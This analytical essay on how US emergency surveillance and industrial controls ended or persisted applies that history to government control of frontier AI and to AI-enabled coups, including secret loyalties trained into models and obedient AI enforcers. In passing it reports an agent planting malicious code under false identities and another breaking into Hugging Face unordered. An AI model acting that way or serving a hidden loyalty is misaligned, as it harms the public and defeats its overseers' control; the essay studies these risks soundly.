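The government used Section 215 of the Patriot Act as the legal basis for collecting Americans' calling records in bulk. A 1998 law had let the FBI demand records about suspected foreign agents from four kinds of business, including hotels and car-hire firms. Section 215 extended this to "any tangible things" held by anyone. From 2006, the FBI had to show that what it demanded was relevant to an authorised investigation. Government lawyers argued that nearly all Americans' calling records were relevant, because analysts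 could find unknown terrorists only by searching a complete collection.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and at that time normally heard only the government's side, approved this in May 2006. The judge signed a ten-page order without a legal opinion, and no judge on the court wrote an opinion explaining the phone programme until August 2013. The order required the companies to hand over new records every day, and the court renewed it about every 90 days.

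Congress had been debating limits on Section 215 while government lawyers were preparing to use it in this way. Because the programme was secret, the public debate did not address it, and Congress rejected some of the proposed limits. Voters could not have learned what the government thought the statute allowed, even by reading it carefully.

Analysts could start from a number with a suspected link to terrorism and follow its contacts for up to three steps. Suppose every phone had been in contact with 100 others, with no overlap. One starting number would then lead to

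100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,100 numbers

The court set rules on which phone numbers analysts could use to start a search, but relied on the NSA to follow them. In 2009 the government admitted that an automated system had been comparing incoming records with a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had the required approval. The NSA's director told the court that no single person had fully understood the system's design. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the agency's reading of the rules "strains credulity". He restricted searches but let the collection continue, largely because the government had repeatedly called it vital to national security. The board later found no evidence of bad faith and blamed the violations on the programme's complexity and size.

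### A leak, a ruling and a new law

*USA Today* described the phone programme in 2006, but the government did not confirm it. On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published the first article based on documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, and officials soon acknowledged both the phone programme and collection under another law, Section 702. The oversight board was in no position to expose either one earlier, because it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012 and its chairman took office days before the first article appeared.

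In January 2014 the board reported that the phone programme had shown "minimal value". It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. The board also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, partly because the statute lets the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records. Two of the five members disagreed with the recommendation to end the programme, but the finding of minimal value undermined Walton's reason for letting the collection continue, which nobody outside the government had been able to test before.

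The leak also gave opponents evidence they needed to challenge the surveillance in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had monitored them. One of Snowden's documents was an order to a Verizon company whose customers included the American Civil Liberties Union, so the union could show that the NSA had collected its records. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in the union's case that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. The judges did not decide the constitutional questions. They declined to stop the programme immediately, because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was already debating what to do.

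Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June 2015, a day after Section 215 had briefly lapsed. The new law banned bulk collection under Section 215, and the collection ended that November. Phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA would need the court's approval to obtain those within two steps of a suspicious number. In the example above, two steps would reach 10,100 numbers instead of more than a million. The Act also made officials review important court opinions for publication and let the court hear from outside lawyers.

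The narrower programme did not last long either. In 2018 the NSA deleted the call records it had gathered since 2015, because phone companies had sent some that it had no right to hold. It shut the programme down in early 2019. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, when Congress and President Trump could not agree on a renewal. The FBI had to go back to the narrower 1998 law, except in investigations that had begun before the lapse or concerned earlier offences.

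### Section 702 after its deadline

Intelligence agencies rely much more heavily on Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008 to authorize by statute the kind of interception begun under Stellar Wind. Congress renewed it only for limited periods. The surveillance court approves officials' general procedures once a year, and officials choose foreign targets abroad without a separate court order for each. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect what Americans say to those targets, and the FBI can search for it without a warrant.

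Reforms have changed how the FBI uses this material. Its searches for Americans' communications fell about 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although they rose slightly in the last year. In 2024 Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval rules into law. None of these changes reduced the collection itself.

Deadlines have usually helped the supporters of Section 702. In 2024 the Senate narrowly missed a midnight deadline before it voted for renewal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* quotes a typical argument from Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, that if the authority lapsed and a bomb then exploded in Grand Central, there would be little doubt about the cause. Legislators risk being blamed for the next attack if they let a power lapse, but they are unlikely to be blamed for renewing it if the public never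 learns about the improper searches that follow.

The argument failed in June 2026. On 30 April, Senator Ron Wyden had allowed a 45-day extension on condition that the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee ask for the publication of a March ruling by the surveillance court (The Washington Times, 2026). The ruling reportedly describes improper searches of Americans' information (POGO, *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*). The administration then missed a statutory deadline for declassifying it (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*).

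On 11 June the House rejected another short extension of Section 702 by 218 votes to 198 (Recording Law, *FISA Section 702 Lapses for the First Time After House Vote*, 2026). Nineteen Republicans joined all but seven Democrats in opposing it (Roll Call, *Where has all the FISA fire gone*, 2026). Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) attributes the collapse in Democratic support to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. Section 702 expired on 12 June, the day the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models.

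Collection did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they expire, and that a company that disobeys an order to comply can be held in contempt of court. The current approval runs until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target and probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two senior Republican senators have urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap, which would base the surveillance on presidential authority again, as it was when it began in 2001.

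Supporters are trying to restore the law before the new Congress meets in January. Some want to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Himes warned that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". By 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include the law in the defence bill. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. That reliance is a serious argument for restoring the law, but it also shows how hard it is to take a power away once agencies have organised their work around it.

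### Fourteen years to end one programme

| Power | Began | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception without warrants under presidential orders | October 2001 | 2007 | Replaced by court orders, and later by Section 702 |
| Bulk internet metadata | October 2001, with a gap in 2004 | 2011 | The NSA concluded that it had little value |
| Bulk phone records | October 2001 | November 2015 | A leak, a court ruling and a new law |
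| Wider access to business records under Section 215 | October 2001 | March 2020 | Congress and the president did not agree on a renewal |
| 14 other Patriot Act provisions with expiry dates | October 2001 | Still in force | Congress made them permanent in 2006 |
| Section 702 | July 2008 | Expired June 2026, with collection until March 2027 | The House rejected an extension |

The bulk phone programme lasted 14 years, and the government did not acknowledge it for more than 11 of them. After the leak, judges and legislators ended it in less than two and a half years. Secrecy therefore accounts for most of the programme's duration. An emergency power over AI that began in 2027 and lasted as long would end in 2041. That is a year after the median date for full automation given by Ege Erdil, who is relatively sceptical about fast progress. One programme can't establish how long such a power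 would last, but this record makes it hard to assume that the middle term in the argument for lock-in is small.

Legal backing also helped the surveillance powers last. When lawyers, companies or newspapers objected to part of Stellar Wind, officials usually found a statute or a judge to support it and went on collecting. Each change added some rules but also made the programme harder to attack as lawless. New institutions then defended the powers. Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004 in response to the failures before 9/11, and in November 2026 the director and two other officials wrote to ask Congress to restore Section 702.

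Officials sometimes give up a power. The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk before Snowden's leak because the program was not useful enough to justify the effort. This example is less reassuring about AI, since a government would probably find control of the best models much more useful than records of who emailed whom.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Congress could respond to an AI crisis with another law passed in 45 days, and officials already use some of the same legal methods. In June 2026 the Commerce Department claimed that export law let it control a foreign customer's use of a model, much as government lawyers had stretched the word "relevant" in Section 215. The order to Anthropic became public at once, so lawyers could challenge the department's reasoning within weeks, whereas nobody outside a small circle could challenge the reading of Section 215 for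 seven years. The classified tests under Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished White House guidance are closer to Section 215, because Congress could renew or extend them without a public debate about how officials use them.

The government could not easily restrict frontier AI without the help of developers and cloud companies, just as it could not have collected the nation's calling records without phone companies. The companies' discomfort may not be much of a safeguard. When phone companies worried about their legal position, the government obtained an order compelling them to comply, which reduced their risk. A developer that has been delaying releases after informal requests might also prefer a formal order, especially if it came with protection from lawsuits.

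Shortly before the 25th anniversary of the attacks, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency drew a different lesson from them in the Oman Observer article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). The article compares that summer's AI incidents with the intelligence that officials failed to put together in 2001. In one incident, an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software under false identities. The article proposes a weekly council of AI developers and security officials, which would need no new agency or statute. The council would send classified assessments to one senior White House official, who could order more government tests and convene an emergency response.

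Acting on early warnings might well prevent the kind of disaster that leads to hasty laws. But the article covers the failures before the attacks, not the powers adopted afterward. A council that reported in secret to one official would have some of Stellar Wind's weaknesses unless Congress and the courts could see what that official ordered.

The comparison between surveillance powers and control over AI is weakest when it comes to what the government takes. When the NSA copied calling records, the phone companies kept the originals and their customers could still make calls. A government that seized a model's weights, or denied chips to everyone else, could take the technology away from the rest of society. The models could also do work for the government, in addition to giving it information.

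People notice when a product disappears, so overt control of AI would probably meet resistance sooner than secret surveillance did. Anthropic knew immediately that the Pentagon had blacklisted it and could sue within days, whereas the American Civil Liberties Union needed a leaked document before it could sue over surveillance. The June order cut off every user of two models, and officials withdrew it after 18 days. Quieter measures would be harder to notice. If a developer kept its best model for government use and never announced it, customers would not know the model existed.

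Concentrated control over AI would also be harder to undo. To end the bulk collection of phone records, Congress only had to make the NSA stop taking them, since the phone companies were still in business. A court ruling that came 14 years late could still end the programme. If one agency had run the only frontier AI developer for ten years, repealing its monopoly would not bring back the competitors, their researchers or their data centres. Rivals would have to start again, perhaps with chips and models that they could get only from the agency, so an equally late ruling might change very little.

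Some members of Congress and the judges of the surveillance court knew about the phone programme for years and let it continue. It ended after Snowden had given the public proof, a plaintiff had used that proof to get a ruling, and an expiry date had forced Congress to vote. The lapse of Section 702 shows that legislators can also act because they distrust the people who would use a power, even without another leak on that scale. But a government that needed fewer people to run its programmes would have fewer insiders who could leak evidence about them.

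## Other emergency controls that ended or stayed

The US government kept its surveillance powers after 9/11 partly because it used them in secret. It could hardly take over an AI developer secretly, so the industries and technologies it controlled openly may be a better guide. The government returned the railways after 26 months and the steel mills after less than two months, but it still controls much of nuclear technology.

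### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs gave the ratchet effect its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the US government grew through two world wars and the Great Depression. Coyne, in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs*, summarises the model. Government grows at its ordinary pace until a crisis, expands suddenly, reaches a peak, retreats part of the way and then resumes its growth from a higher level. The ratchet is the difference between this level and the one that government would have reached without the crisis. Suppose an index of government power stood at 100 before a crisis, rose to 160 and fell back to 120, when ordinary growth would have taken it to 105. The ratchet would be

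120 − 105 = 15

Higgs cares more about the range of decisions a government controls than about how much it spends. Drafting soldiers gives a government a new kind of power, while hiring them at market wages makes its budget bigger. Higgs thinks officials are tempted to give orders instead of paying because the cost doesn't appear in anyone's tax bill. An order to hold back an AI model has the same attraction, since most of the burden falls on the developer and its customers.

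In a crisis, the public wants the government to act quickly and has little time to debate how. Afterwards, people who gained from the new arrangements defend them, officials make the controls less irritating, and younger people have never known anything else. Giving up some powers helps the government keep the rest, because it reassures people that the government gives power back. Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, adds that opportunists inside and outside government drive the process, and that agencies, laws and court precedents remain after the crisis.

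In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) object that ratchet theories don't explain what lets powers rise but stops them from falling. They also doubt that people would keep agreeing to emergency powers if those powers reliably became permanent. They attribute the growth of executive power mainly to long-term changes in technology and population, and point out that individual rights may have grown too. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

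Statistical tests of the thesis have produced mixed results. Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, studied economic crises in 70 countries from 1966 to 2010 and found mostly insignificant effects on the size and scope of government, though inflation and currency crises reduced regulation. Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2001), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, found that government spending in rich countries rose relative to GDP during recessions and only partly fell back afterward. They estimated the long-run ratchet at about 2% of GDP.

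In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (History News Network, 2008), Higgs replied to critics that spending figures miss changes in institutions and beliefs. The Second World War, for example, gave a generation of ambitious Americans contacts and a taste for power that shaped foreign policy for decades. The point is fair, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, since almost every crisis leaves some beliefs changed. It is easier to check whether a particular control ended and who was able to end it.

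### Railways and steel

President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 to move troops and supplies for the First World War. The government paid the owners a standard return to rent the lines but never owned them, according to Burns's *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* says Congress promised in 1918 to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty.

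William McAdoo, who ran the railways for Wilson, wanted five more years of federal control. He argued that 21 months was too short to plan and carry out improvements, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*. Railway unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. The owners wanted their lines back, and they had legal title, a promise in statute and support in Congress. The government returned the lines on 1 March 1920.

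The government returned the railways before the deadline required it. The Senate had not ratified the Treaty of Versailles, so the 21 months had not begun, and a president who wanted to keep the railways could have used the delay. The *Transportation Act of 1920*, which ended federal control, also gave regulators new powers over minimum rates, mergers and the sale of railway shares. The owners got their property back, but the government had more say over it than before the war, much as Higgs would predict.

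The steel companies recovered their mills faster. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike was due to begin. A 1947 law would have let Truman order the workers back for 80 days, but Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that Congress had passed it over his veto and many people saw it as hostile to labour. The companies sued, and a government lawyer told the trial judge that courts could not control the president's emergency powers, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three, and Truman returned the mills.

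Judges ruled against President Truman during a war, so they are likely, but not certain, to defer to a president in an AI crisis. But Truman's order rested on no specific statute, according to the official summary of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), while a president who used the Defense Production Act or export controls against an AI developer could cite one. And only two of the six justices in the 1952 majority insisted that the president needed specific legal authority for a seizure, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

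### Nuclear technology

The government had built the nuclear industry itself during the war, so there were no private owners to satisfy. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 while the Baruch Plan was under negotiation, turning wartime control into a peacetime monopoly with no expiry date. The Act gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. It also made information about nuclear weapons and fissile material secret by default, even if a private scientist discovered it.

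Electricity companies and equipment makers wanted to build reactors, but they had never owned any, so they could not sue to get them back. They needed Congress to change the law, and by 1954 the government had its own reasons to agree. The Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, so secrecy protected less than before, and President Eisenhower wanted to promote civilian nuclear power at home and abroad. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under licence.

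The government ended its nuclear monopoly only for the technology it wanted others to develop. Companies could not own nuclear fuel until 1964, and the government did not privatise its uranium enrichment business until 1998. It kept the technology that gave it military power, and it still owns the weapons and enforces the secrecy rules.

A comparable monopoly on frontier AI that began in 2027 would open to private companies in 2035. Eight years is long enough to matter for the middle step of the argument for lock-in, because many forecasters expect AI to replace a great deal of human work before 2035.

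### Encryption

American officials tried to control encryption by treating strong versions as munitions, which companies needed a licence to export. In the 1990s they generally limited exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In 1995 a researcher in France found one such key in about eight days by trying possible keys on a network of computers. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values. The Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys.

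Software companies opposed the export rules because they were losing foreign sales, and cryptographers and civil liberties groups opposed them on principle. They could lobby Congress and go to court, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that the rules violated free speech, though it later agreed to rehear the case. They could also partly ignore the policy. Few customers wanted the Clipper chip, foreign programmers wrote their own software, and the American programmer Philip Zimmermann's free encryption program had already spread abroad. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

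The encryption controls dated from the Cold War, so they show how a restriction can fail more than how an emergency power ends. But the legal basis for export controls did come to depend on emergency powers. When the main statute lapsed in 1994, President Clinton declared a national emergency to keep the rules in force, so the Commerce Department kept powers that Congress had let expire. Presidents relied on such declarations for most of the time until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

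In the 1970s a Senate committee found that 470 provisions of federal law gave the president emergency powers and that four obsolete emergencies were still in effect, according to the history site Bunk. Congress tightened the rules in 1976, but presidents went on to renew an emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, for more than 45 years.

### Emergencies in other countries

Four American cases are too few to show how often emergency powers last. Nine out of ten constitutions provide for emergencies, and at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019, according to *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024). A chapter of that book, *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, examines how quickly countries regained their earlier civil liberties and quality of institutions after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very rapidly. Recovery took longer where the constitution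 gave the executive more power during an emergency, and some countries may never have recovered in practice.

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if four in 100 democracies normally eroded in a given period, seven in 100 would erode under an emergency. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59% for the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

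The fever in that title also describes the main difficulty with this research. Countries in trouble declare more emergencies, and they might have become less democratic anyway. Imagine 100 democracies, of which 20 are in trouble and have a 20% chance of eroding, while the other 80 have a 5% chance. Half of the troubled ones declare an emergency, but only a tenth of the healthy ones do. If emergencies had no effect at all, the rates of erosion would be

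with an emergency: (10 × 20% + 8 × 5%) ÷ 18 ≈ 13.3%

without an emergency: (10 × 20% + 72 × 5%) ÷ 82 ≈ 6.8%

Emergencies would seem to almost double the risk even though they had caused none of it. Researchers can't adjust for a president's private plan to stay in office, as they can for measurable trouble such as an economic crisis. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that economic crises make emergencies over political turmoil more likely.

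Natural disasters offer a better test, because governments don't cause earthquakes. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied established democracies from 1973 to 2018 and found that democratic decline was associated with emergencies over human-caused domestic events, but not with disaster emergencies. But in *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) think it plausible that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power, and they found more damage to basic rights where an emergency was easier to declare. The findings may differ because established democracies cope better than other countries. An AI-enabled attack would fall into the group of emergencies that Peltz linked to decline, where selection is also hardest to rule out.

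COVID-19 reduced the selection problem by striking almost every country at once. By early May 2020, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) scored 144 countries from March to December 2020 on seven kinds of violation, including censorship, abusive policing and emergency measures with no end date. It did not count ordinary lockdowns as violations. The average violation score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 14 countries had no violations. Between the spring and the end of the year, scores fell in 55 countries, rose in 14 and stayed the same in 66.

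Edgell and colleagues found no relationship between a country's overall score and its reported death rate, so there is little sign that the violations made people safer. Fifty-one countries had imposed measures without a time limit, and 43 still had such measures in December, when it was too early to tell which would become permanent. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely. Parliament ended that arrangement in June but made it easier to declare a medical emergency, and in 2022 Orbán declared another emergency over the war in Ukraine.

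The COVID-19 pandemic harmed democracy less than some had feared. V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, had warned in its briefing *Pandemic Backsliding* that 48 countries were at high risk of decline. A later review, *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, cites assessments that the pandemic caused no further global decline in 2020 and had a limited effect in 2021, though it worsened existing problems in some countries. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports that countries whose democracies were already weakening were more likely to formally suspend their human rights treaty obligations, although these suspensions then had mitigating effects.

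Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies. The risk was also higher in countries with a better rule of law, and permissive emergency provisions raised it too. American officials who usually stay within the law in normal times might therefore not do so in an AI crisis.

### What made control end

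The railway and steel owners could take their businesses back because the businesses still existed and still employed people who knew how to run them. AI developers would be in the same position after a short restriction like the June order against Anthropic, but not if the government had merged them into a single project and bought out their shareholders. After a few years, such a project would resemble the nuclear monopoly, with nobody outside it who could demand its return.

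Courts and legislatures also need to be able to act. Peltz found less abuse in countries with an independent high court, opposition parties able to investigate the government, and well-designed emergency rules. The United States has independent courts and an active Congress, but its emergency rules are weak, as the Iran declaration shows. The draft amendment to the Defense Production Act would improve them by limiting some controls to about 18 months. A fixed period is safer than the promise to the railway owners because officials can't extend it by arguing that the emergency has not ended.

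Copying defeated the controls on encryption, but it would defeat controls on AI only for models whose weights were already public. For other models, much would depend on whether the government still wanted control. Governments give up control more readily when it has become a burden. The railways lost money under federal management, and the nuclear monopoly was holding back an industry that Eisenhower wanted to promote. Control of frontier AI would probably become more valuable to a government as the models improved. It would also be harder to separate civilian uses from dangerous ones than it was to separate power stations from bombs in 1954, because the same AI model can write software for a bank and find ways to break into one. Officials might license weaker models to companies and keep the strongest for themselves. Most customers would think things had returned to normal, but the government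 would still have its advantage.

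## Whether control becomes irreversible when enforcement needs few people

The railway and steel owners got their businesses back because officials obeyed the law. A government that wanted to keep control of frontier AI after losing a vote or a lawsuit would need people willing to ignore the result. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need.

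Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police, officials and technicians to carry out orders. These people can refuse an order, carry it out slowly, leak it or change sides, and a ruler who expects this has a reason to stay within limits. If AI systems could do the same work and always obeyed, that reason would disappear. Courts could still rule against the government, but their rulings would have no effect unless somebody acted on them.

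A government could lawfully hold emergency control over AI for years, and much of the daily work, such as reviewing licence applications, would need no soldiers. If a court or legislature ordered it to give up that control, or if it lost an election, it might have to arrest opponents or disperse crowds to keep control. People who had enforced licensing rules without complaint might refuse to help with that.

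### Officers who refused in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which had the power to demand that he lift it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how individual officers responded. At 22:46 Colonel Kim Moon-sang received a request to let troop helicopters enter Seoul's airspace. He refused three times because nobody would clearly explain the flight's purpose. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes late, and at 01:02 the lawmakers demanded an end to martial law.

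The vote came 82 minutes after the helicopters arrived, so that delay would not have been enough without other refusals. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, had orders to drag the lawmakers out. He later said that he had judged this "clearly illegal" and refused, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). Another colonel kept his men on the far side of a bridge. Yoon also sent troops to the election commission to seize the servers. The Korea Times (2024) reported that some of them stalled by eating instant noodles at a convenience store. All seven lawyers in the military counterintelligence command's legal office had objected to the seizure.

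Many others obeyed. Kwak himself had sent troops to parliament, and several army corps deployed soldiers. Won counts the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, among those who resisted, because he did not carry out an order to arrest lawmakers. But the Constitutional Court removed Cho from office in December 2025 for sending hundreds of officers to support martial law (Newsday, 2025). When the court removed Yoon earlier, the judges credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively (Asia Business Daily, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, in English).

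Some of the officers had reason to fear prison. One lawmaker described the troops as "soft-pedaling" their orders, and Semafor's *South Korea’s military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) suggests they may have remembered the prosecutions after earlier coups. Yoon's own case shows that the danger was real. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that the court upheld a seven-year sentence against him in July 2026, and that he was appealing a life sentence for rebellion. A court can't deter an AI system by threatening it with prison, so the system would refuse only if its training led it to.

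Automating Colonel Kim's job wouldn't necessarily have helped Yoon. Software that approved every military flight would have let the helicopters through, but software that required a clear purpose might have blocked them, as he did. The designers would have chosen the rule long before, probably without thinking about a coup.

### Three ways to do without enforcers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, military strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They describe three ways a small group could use this AI to take or keep power.

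The simplest way for leaders to enforce their control with few people is to build an AI workforce that openly obeys them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a foreign rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. A demand for obedience might sound reasonable, since the head of state usually commands the armed forces. Forethought expects weaker scrutiny in wars, pandemics and other emergencies, when leaders may deploy AI quickly under emergency powers. An AI crisis could therefore give a government both control of the leading models and an excuse to put them in charge of enforcement.

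A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group that has been trained into an AI system. For example, a chief executive might replace the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could then build it into their successors, and eventually the armed forces could buy weapons that secretly obeyed the executive. An April 2025 paper argued that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, partly because it takes a lot of technical work. Automating the research would remove many of the people who might notice, but detection methods might also improve.

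A small group could also keep the most dangerous capabilities for itself and use them to hack the army's autonomous weapons, or to design and build its own. Building its own could work even if the existing army had not been automated, but it would require factories that can run with few people. The group would also need a large lead, because others with equally good models could detect the plan and defend themselves.

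Of these, the obedient workforce is the most relevant to emergency control, because a government can buy one through its normal procurement. Secret loyalties would endanger the government as much as the public. Exclusive access is the closest to existing practice, since Anthropic and the White House have both limited who may use the Mythos model. But restricting a model because it is good at hacking is very different from using it against a parliament. Hacking the army's weapons also gives a group an army only if many of those weapons can operate without soldiers.

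### Twenty commanders or three

A simple calculation shows why the number of enforcers might matter. Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if 20 commanders all comply, each complies with probability 0.95, and they decide independently. The probability of success is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

If machines that always obey replaced 17 of the commanders, only three people could refuse:

0.95³ ≈ 0.86, or 86%

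An order that usually failed would now usually succeed, although the remaining commanders were no more obedient than before.

But commanders don't decide independently. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing. He studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed participants for 300 hours. Soldiers can't easily tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Plotters often seize the main radio station because they need to convince the rest of the military that almost everyone already supports them, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

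The calculation changes a great deal if commanders share the same expectations. Suppose that nine times out of ten they all expect the order to succeed, and all comply. The other time they have doubts, and each complies with probability 0.5. Each commander still complies 95% of the time overall, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. But the probability that all of them comply is now

with 20 commanders: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.90

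with 3 commanders: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.91

Replacing 17 commanders now adds about one percentage point instead of 50. The order succeeds or fails mainly because of what the commanders expect.

Real cases probably fall somewhere between these two calculations. Colonel Kim first refused the helicopters 19 minutes after the declaration because he hadn't been given a clear purpose for them. He can't have known by then who would win. The Strategy Bridge points out that plotters in Turkey seized broadcasters in 2016 and still failed. In Ghana in 1967, mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, which suggests that loyalty can matter more than a convincing broadcast. Some people refuse an illegal order regardless of what they expect others to do, and replacing them with machines would make such an order more likely to succeed.

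AI could also change what the remaining people expect. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though all the high-level officers supported it. If the troops had been machines that obeyed those officers, everyone else would have had much more reason to expect the coup to succeed and go along with it. A government that still employed thousands of soldiers could get some of this benefit by using AI to read their messages and punish the first few who complained, so that the others never learned how many shared their doubts.

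A government also would not have to automate its whole army. Capozza's *When Coups Win* models a coup as a coordination problem among elites, whose importance depends on their weapons, their command authority and how close they are to the centre of power. On this account, a few automated units in the capital could matter more than a large conventional army near the border. Capozza also argues that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk, which helps explain why about half of coups succeed. If so, AI might increase the number of attempts without much changing the share that succeed.

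Even without automation, a government may also become more secure once it survives its first challenge. In Little's *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (2017), officers who have seen a regime survive know that it is fairly strong. They may not rebel, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to do nothing. Emergency control that outlasted one serious confrontation might therefore be harder to end, even if the government still needed all its soldiers.

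### When people would stop being needed

For lock-in to happen in this way, emergency control has to last longer than the government's dependence on people who could refuse. If control lasts L years and this dependence lasts N years, both counted from the day the government takes control, the condition is

L > N

Neither number is known, but a simple model shows how much they matter. Suppose control begins in 2027 and has a constant 10% or 30% chance of ending each year. The table gives the probability that it survives until people are no longer needed to enforce it.

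| People no longer needed from | 10% chance of ending each year | 30% chance of ending each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 73% | 34% |
| 2035 | 43% | 6% |
| 2040 | 25% | 1% |

Slow automation almost eliminates the danger if control is easy to end, but control that is hard to end still has a one-in-four chance of surviving to the latest date in the table. These figures simplify by assuming that control is equally likely to end in any year. In practice, a government is more likely to lose power in an election year, and the bulk collection of phone records after 9/11 lasted 14 years largely because it was secret.

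AI is closest to replacing people in office work. Under supervision, agents could do much of the work of monitoring communications and searching records, and the tasks they can complete are quickly getting longer. But relying on them to run a secret police force in a crisis would be risky. In the first tests by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, agents could not yet do open-ended research. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 carried out a complicated operation that nobody ordered, and an agent that ignores its developer's limits might also ignore a ruler's.

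Autonomous weapons need a different kind of reliability. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. This opinion deserves some weight because the company had a commercial reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, but it concerns one company's models and is weak evidence about weapons built for a single purpose. The dispute also shows that the Pentagon didn't want a supplier to rule out this use. A drone that chooses its own targets could kill a protester or frighten a crowd, but it couldn't search a ministry or guard prisoners.

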